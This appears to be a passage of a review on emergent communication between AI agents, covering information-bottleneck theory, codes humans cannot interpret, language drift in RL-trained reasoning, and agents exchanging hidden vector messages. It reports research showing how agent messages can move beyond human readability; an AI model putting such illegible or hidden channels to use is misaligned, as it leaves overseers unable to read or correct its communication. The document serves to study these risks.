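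Here agent k sees x_k, sends messages m_k and receives messages m₋ₖ from the others. Its task loss is 𝓛_k, and it needs to find out y_k. The weights λ set the penalty for each bit an agent sends and the reward for each relevant bit it receives. This is a distributed information bottleneck because each agent compresses its own observation separately.

Xiao and colleagues prove three things. The first two results replace the mutual informations with quantities that networks can compute, an upper bound for the information sent and a lower bound for the relevant information received. The third limits the generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's average loss on its n training examples and its expected loss on new ones. In its simplest case it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

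$$\text{gap} \le 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{e^{D}}{n\,\delta}}$$

where σ measures how much the loss varies, and D is a divergence that measures how far training has moved the network's weights from a distribution fixed in advance. (The paper's definition of this term and its proof differ by an exponent; the formula here follows the proof.)

Quadrupling the data halves the bound, but D affects it far more. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, so σ is at most 0.5, and there are 10,000 examples with δ = 0.05. The bound on the gap is then 0.045 if D is 0 and 6.6 if D is 10. A bound of 6.6 is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1, and networks with many thousands of weights usually end up much further than 10 from their initial weights.

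The bound also contains no term for the messages. Xiao and colleagues argue in a remark that a smaller D corresponds to a lower I(x;m), but do not prove it, and it is false in general. A sender that always sends the same symbol has a complexity of 0, even if its partner has changed its weights a great deal to memorise the training data. So the theorem does not establish that simpler codes generalise better.

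The evidence for that claim comes from an experiment in which the researchers built a small 5G network with two agents. One predicted the traffic of phone apps and sent messages to the other, which allocated radio resources. The gap between training and test accuracy was smaller than with an earlier method that trains the communication module separately. The two methods differ in more than the penalty on information, and the experiment did not measure D.

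The other paper, *SANEmerg*, proves only the upper bound on the information sent. Its agents combine a penalty on information with a filter that ranks the parts of a message by usefulness and drops the least useful when bandwidth is short. On the same kind of network, they reached an accuracy of about 96% at 250 bits per second, while the earlier method peaked at about 76% and needed nearly 750. When bandwidth was plentiful, the penalty alone raised accuracy more than the filter alone did. This result is better evidence that the penalty helps than the comparison with the earlier method, because it compares versions of one system.

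Both papers call I(x;m) a measure of computational complexity, but a message can have low I(x;m) and still be hard to compute. For example, whether a large number is prime is a single bit, but working it out can take a great deal of computing.

### Simple codes that people cannot read

People who supervise a team of agents may want to know what the messages mean, but even a simple code can be very hard to interpret. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, studied the photograph game whose results Kharitonov and colleagues later explained by entropy minimisation. Both agents saw the same two photographs, from two of 463 categories, and the sender had to indicate which one was the target. The sender had 100 symbols to choose from, though vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols gave the same pattern.

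Kharitonov and colleagues pointed out that comparing brightness takes far fewer bits than naming categories. Because the sender sees both photographs, it needs only 1 bit to indicate whether the target is the brighter or the darker one. A vocabulary of two symbols is too small to name the categories.

But brightness is only an example, because Bouchacourt and Baroni never identified the property that their agents used. They inferred from several tests that it was low-level. In the most striking test, agents trained on photographs saw random noise instead and still picked the right one of two noise patterns 95% of the time. When the experimenters swapped the target and the other pattern, the sender's most probable symbol changed in over 99% of cases, so the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs rather than a fixed property of either.

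The experimenters also compared how the agents represented the images internally. The similarities between images were almost the same for the sender and the receiver (a rank correlation of 0.98), but they correlated only weakly with the similarities in the input (0.33). The agents represented two photographs of avocados far apart, although the two were close together in the input, and represented a cabin in a field and a telephone almost identically. The agents made little use of the category information available to them, even though their input came from a network that had learned to recognise such categories.

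To address this, Bouchacourt and Baroni also showed the two agents different photographs of the same categories, such as two different beavers, so that they could not rely on details of a particular image. The agents were right 83% of the time on new photographs and 87% of the time on noise.

An agent's message can be obscure because its symbols are arbitrary or because people have no word for what the symbols mean. If symbol 17 always meant "beaver", an observer could work that out from examples. It would be hard to work out that a symbol stood for a comparison along some direction in a 4,096-number description of an image.

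Kharitonov and colleagues recommended giving agents varied challenges that demand a rich code. But requiring more bits does not by itself make a code readable. In the game of *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), the receiver must pick the target from 128 images, which takes about 7 bits. The paper warns that agents could still succeed with a kind of hash code, a short string computed from low-level visual detail. For example, seven comparisons of brightness in different parts of the image would identify the target as well as a description of its contents.

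The variety of the challenges is probably the more important part of the advice, since a hash code that suits one task is unlikely to suit many. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch with a generic visual processor* (2021) reports that agents trained without labels developed messages people could interpret, and describes this as a first step towards annotating images without human supervision.

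### The same bits from different causes

With a bias of 0.10, the best a sender can do in Crawford and Sobel's game is to reveal whether the state is above or below 0.3, which takes 0.88 bits. A pair with identical interests whose only task is to find out whether the state is above 0.3 would use the same two messages in the same states, so its code would also have 0.88 bits. Nobody could tell from the states and messages which pair had a conflict of interest.

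Very low entropy is equally ambiguous. Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents repeated one symbol because nothing they sent would have been credible, but a fully cooperative sender could do the same if its receiver already knew everything. High entropy is ambiguous too, because messages can carry information that helps only the sender or, as Lowe and colleagues showed, information that affects nobody.

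Measuring rewards is more informative here than measuring bits. If each agent earns more than it would after training without a channel, the messages benefit both. To distinguish between the two 0.88-bit pairs, an experimenter could reward the cooperative pair for exact answers, as the biased sender's receiver already is. The cooperative pair would then have a reason to add messages, while the biased sender would still be limited to two messages.

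## Messages between language-model agents

Agents built from large language models share a language before they exchange any messages, because both sender and receiver have learned from human text what most words mean. Developers usually train each model separately and then connect them with written instructions, so nothing in training encourages a pair to develop its own code. The messages are also much longer than those in signalling games. A plan or summary can run to hundreds of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

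Entropy and mutual information are defined the same way for language-model agents, but nobody can calculate them by listing every possible message. The number game had only 256 inputs, so Kharitonov and colleagues could count every symbol. A paragraph of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10⁵⁰⁰ possible paragraphs. Nearly every paragraph in a sample would be unique, so the plug-in estimate of entropy would be close to the logarithm of the sample size. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so H(m) is larger than the amount of information their messages convey.

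A language model gives a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives p(m|x), the probability of message m given input x. The overall probability of the message, p(m), is still hard to compute. Tests that swap messages between inputs need no probabilities, so they work unchanged. Researchers can rarely compare a message with the minimum for its task, because nobody knows how few bits it takes to explain, say, how to repair a program.

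### One model summarises for another

In 2025, He and colleagues studied systems in which one model reads a long document and a question and writes a summary, and a second model answers from the summary. They tested senders from three model families on medical records, financial filings and scientific papers, among other texts. To estimate how much information a summary m carries about its document, they compared the documents x₁ to x_N:

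$$\hat I = \text{average of } \log_2 \frac{p(m|x_i)}{\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}p(m|x_l)}$$

Here x_i is the document the sender summarised. The estimate is high if this document makes the summary much more probable than the others do. It cannot exceed log₂ N, the ceiling mentioned earlier, because the average in the denominator includes the term for x_i and so is at least 1/N of the numerator.

With N documents, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N bits, which is 4.3 bits for 20 documents. A summary containing only a patient's name could reach that limit, so the estimate shows how well a summary identifies its document, not how many details it keeps. The paper calls the estimator unbiased, but it must underestimate the information in any summary that carries more than log₂ N bits. The estimate is still useful, because on web pages, summaries with higher estimates helped a model predict the text better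 (a correlation of −0.84 with prediction error).

Larger senders wrote shorter and better summaries. Summaries from a Qwen-2.5 model with 7 billion parameters led to 1.6 times the accuracy of those from a model with 1.5 billion. They were also 4.6 times shorter and had 5.5 times as much estimated information per token. Each summary therefore had only about 1.2 times as much estimated information (5.5 / 4.6), so most of the higher density came from using fewer words. On the medical records, the larger sender needed only 1.3% more computation per summary because it wrote so much less. Asking for three, six or nine sentences left accuracy and estimated information largely unchanged.

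Improving the sender also helped more than improving the receiver. On the medical records, enlarging the sender from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the receiver from 70 billion to 405 billion raised it by 12%. The receiver was already large, however, which biases the comparison towards the sender. Receivers did no better with summaries from their own model family, which is consistent with the models using ordinary language rather than a code specific to the family. The experiments did not train the models together, so they do not show whether joint training would produce such a code.

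### When a short relay is better than the full record

A single agent that works through a long task can see all its earlier steps. In a team, each agent may see only its own part and a short relay from the agent before it. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, treat the relay as an information bottleneck. Write c for everything the earlier agent has seen and done, m for the relay, and y for the result the next agent has to produce. The best relay minimises I(c;m) − β I(m;y), where the second term assumes that the next agent's instructions are known. Passing on everything gives H(c) − β I(c;y). Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the gain from using a relay:

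$$\text{gain} = H(c|m) - \beta\,\big[I(c;y) - I(m;y)\big]$$

The first term measures how much material the relay leaves out, and the bracket measures how much useful information is lost with it. Yu and colleagues assume that β is higher for stronger models, which can find what they need in a cluttered record and so benefit less from a short one.

By itself, the formula is a poor measure of accuracy, because it counts every omitted bit as a benefit, whether or not that bit would have confused the next agent. Suppose the record contains 1,000 bits, of which 10 matter to the next agent, and the relay keeps 50 bits, including 8 of those 10. It omits 950 bits, 2 of which matter, so the gain is 950 − 2β, which is positive for any β below 475. Sending nothing also gives a positive gain for any β below 100.

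Yu and colleagues judged from the structure of each task whether a short relay would be enough, without measuring β or the number of bits in a relay. They then tested whether teams did better on the tasks where they expected a short relay to suffice. The table shows the team's score minus the score of a single agent that followed the same plan and could see the full record.

| Task | Short relay expected to be enough | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
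|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a text world | Yes | +0.194 | +0.157 | +0.023 |
| Collecting facts into a table | Yes | +0.079 | +0.063 | +0.028 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | Yes | +0.011 | +0.183 | +0.028 |
| Online shopping | No | +0.080 | +0.086 | −0.003 |
| Travel plans, budget and other strict limits | No | +0.017 | +0.161 | −0.233 |
| Office software | No | −0.005 | −0.086 | −0.014 |

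Teams did better in all nine comparisons where the researchers expected a short relay to be enough, and in four of the other nine. The results fit less well with the prediction that the team's advantage shrinks as models get stronger. It shrank from GPT-4o-mini to Qwen3.5-27B in five of the six rows, but from Qwen2.5-7B to GPT-4o-mini in only three. Some differences are also tiny. A change of −0.005 in the office tasks is one task in 210, whereas −0.233 is 42 of 180 travel plans.

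On the household tasks, whether a team outperformed a single agent working without an imposed plan depended on the model. The strongest model succeeded 90.3% of the time alone and 89.5% of the time in a team. The weakest model succeeded 36.6% of the time alone and 54.5% of the time in a team.

The most direct evidence about the content of relays comes from an experiment in which the researchers deleted the object's location and state from the household relays. The success rate fell by 1.5 percentage points for each of the two weaker models and by 5.2 for the strongest. These losses are small for such important information, presumably because the second agent could often find the object by itself.

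### Shorter messages with practice

People who repeatedly refer to the same things shorten their descriptions. According to earlier studies, multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, keep writing long ones. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained such models to shorten their messages without showing them examples of people doing it.

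The sender describes one of four images, and the receiver tries to pick it out. Each image is the target five times. For every turn in the simulated training games, the researchers generated four descriptions and tested them on a receiver model. They trained the sender to prefer the shortest successful description to all longer or unsuccessful ones. The training never compared a description with those from earlier turns, but descriptions still shrank during a game. A likely reason is that the shared history let shorter ones succeed.

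In games with human receivers, messages about photographs became 41% shorter over the course of a game, while success rose by about 15%. For tangrams, abstract shapes without standard names, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. Senders trained for success alone were more accurate on the photographs, but their messages became 7% longer. When senders were trained only to be brief, a simulated receiver's accuracy was close to chance. The networks that Chaabouni and colleagues trained from scratch also wrote long messages when training did not penalize length.

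The agents used fewer words, but the task did not get simpler. Choosing one of four images never takes more than 2 bits. The agents cut redundancy, such as a mention of kites when two of the images contained kites. The shortened messages remained readable, and people responded to them faster than to the messages of models that did not adapt. The method favours readable messages because only the sender learned from the games, while the receiver's understanding of English stayed fixed.

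### Artificial languages in a prompt

Invented words prevent a model from falling back on a familiar vocabulary. In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) gave two copies of Llama 3 70B an artificial language with random words such as "watopo" for coloured shapes in groups of one, two or three. The language was in the prompt, and the models' weights never changed. After each turn, the word the sender had produced replaced the old one in its vocabulary.

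The pairs of agents succeeded in about 70% of turns in the first round and 75% of later turns, but this improvement was not significant. Topographic similarity rose significantly. In the most structured language, "pepi" came to mean two and "pitite" three, but the words hardly distinguished colours. The more structured a language was, the more regularly it extended to new objects (r = 0.74).

In experiments by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, the languages became less efficient. Words grew longer as pairs of language-model agents communicated, and longer still when new agents learned the language over eight generations. The share of distinct words for the 27 possible objects fell from 71% to 52%. That left about 14 distinct words, which can convey at most 3.8 bits each, while identifying every object takes 4.75 bits. The researchers suggest that the models had no reason to save memory, since the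 whole vocabulary fitted into the prompt. They also note that always choosing the most probable continuation may have encouraged repetition.

Results for colour categories are more favourable, though the models did not communicate with each other. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, a later version of their study of invented colour words, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) first asked 39 models to name colours in English. Many used simpler systems than English speakers do, and none matched English perfectly. In the test with invented words, Gemma and Qwen, like Llama, developed efficient but simple systems. They may not have matched Gemini's range because the task requires learning from dozens of examples in a prompt.

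The prompts described each colour as three numbers without saying that they stood for a colour, but the models may still have recognised the format. In the English test, all the models had trouble when the researchers replaced the usual computer colour codes with CIELAB coordinates. Gemini also developed compact categories for circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line, but the researchers did not measure the efficiency of those categories. These results do not show that two models working together would develop an efficient code.

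### Drift from ordinary language

An agent stays closer to English when the agent receiving its messages has a fixed understanding of English. This constraint weakens if both agents learn together. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that joint training rewards agents for communicating the distinctions their partners need, whether or not people can interpret them. It cites a 2019 experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents that had first learned a human language drifted away from it when rewarded for a non-linguistic task. In a 2020 experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues, the meanings of words also changed. Both experiments used much smaller networks than today's language models.

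More recent evidence comes from the reasoning that a single model writes before it answers. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define a model's drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the model writes. They prove that drift has no upper limit if training rewards only correct final answers, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does limit drift.

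The paper also proves that loosening any limit on drift allows a higher expected reward. The definition of drift covers more than unusual language, so this doesn't imply that readable reasoning must reduce performance. If people answer a question correctly half the time, a model that answers correctly 99% of the time has a drift of 2.3 bits, and one that answers correctly 99.9999% of the time has a drift of 9.0 bits, even if every word is plain English. The paper acknowledges that the extra drift can come entirely from the answers.

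Three small models were each trained on school mathematics five times by reward and five times by imitation. Other models then tried to guess each answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question. The last column compares their success rates for the two training methods, added up over different amounts of reasoning. A negative figure means that reasoning from the reward-trained models was harder to follow.

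| Model | Accuracy, reward | Accuracy, imitation | Difference in legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The pattern was the same when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They attribute this to Qwen already being able to solve many of the problems and mostly having to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to discover new behaviour. However, Qwen is the only model on its side of that contrast. Llama and Gemma were also wrong most of the time, and a reader may fail to follow muddled reasoning even when it is written in ordinary language.

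Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma had more trouble following one another's reasoning after reward training than after imitation training. Emergent languages differ between training runs in a similar way. But the models in this experiment were not trained to send each other messages, so applying the result to teams of agents is an extrapolation. In a team, the need to understand each other could slow the drift in the agents' language, or their language could drift together.

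Language-model agents can often understand text that people find hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to condense documents without keeping them readable for people. The condensed text kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the length. In a small test with ten passages, people answered fewer questions correctly from the condensed versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. Models from other families could often read the text too, so it was not a private code between two models.

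Condensing text reduces its total bits by a smaller proportion than its length. Measured with one Llama model, average surprisal was 3.3 bits per token for ordinary passages and 7.5 for condensed ones. At 27.9% of the original length, total surprisal would therefore fall by only about 36%. This estimate is rough because the length and surprisal figures may come from different texts.

### Vectors in place of words

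Some systems skip text and pass a model's internal numbers directly to another model. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits, while one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most 17.2 bits. The models may not use all of this capacity, and Zhang and Emu found in 2026 that an overall score can hide what the vectors do.

On school mathematics, adding messages lowered a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.00 percentage point, which looks like no effect. Messages from a different problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing them with the right ones restored 5.17 of those points. With eight billion parameters, both effects reversed. Messages from a different problem raised accuracy by 3.96 points, and replacing them with the right ones lowered it by 2.29. A further comparison, between the sender's message and one the receiver produced for itself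 with the same amount of computation, showed that a second agent was not always useful even when the message's content was.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) gives clearer evidence that vectors can convey facts. Diffusion language models produce text by refining many tokens at once rather than in order. In an artificial task, the right message raised the receiver's accuracy from 8.6% to 72.9%, while a message about a different answer produced 9.3% accuracy. When the experimenters changed the fact given to the sender, the receiver chose the new answer 72.9% of the time.

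On ordinary science questions, the right message raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.8%, and a wrong one lowered it to 46.8%. The 34-point gap between the two shows that the receiver responds strongly to the message's content, but about 26 of those points are harm from wrong messages and only 8 are the benefit of communicating. Neither study measured how many bits the receivers used.

Among agents trained from scratch, continuous channels allowed more complex codes than discrete ones. Language models that train together by exchanging vectors might also use more bits than their task requires, but that is an extrapolation from these results.

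### What people can do with a readable message

Human speech carries only tens of bits per second, a limit that does not apply to the vectors that agents can exchange. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that when agents give up a shared language, bystanders can no longer read their messages.

The studies of summaries and relays show how useful it can be to read agents' messages. He and colleagues sorted the summaries that led to errors into three groups, each needing a different repair: 36% contained a wrong answer, 33% contained no answer, and 30% left out necessary details. Yu and colleagues could delete an object's location from a relay and leave the rest intact. When agents exchange vectors instead of text, a person can still replace a message and watch what the receiver does, but cannot see which fact is wrong or missing.

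Messages made of discrete symbols can still be hard for people to understand, as the codes that agents learn from scratch show. Familiar words can be hard to understand too, if the agents stop using them in the usual way. For example, one of Sullivan and Koller's models wrote recognisable English but confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it.

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a test of whether agents mean the same thing by a term. The agents judge whether the term applies to each event in a shared set, and the procedure certifies only terms on which they rarely disagree. Repeating the test can reveal whether meanings have drifted. Restricting agents to certified terms reduced disagreement by 72% to 96% in simulations and by 51% with fine-tuned language models. Agents could still agree on a meaning that no person would expect, so the test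 would have to include human judgements if people are to rely on reading the messages.
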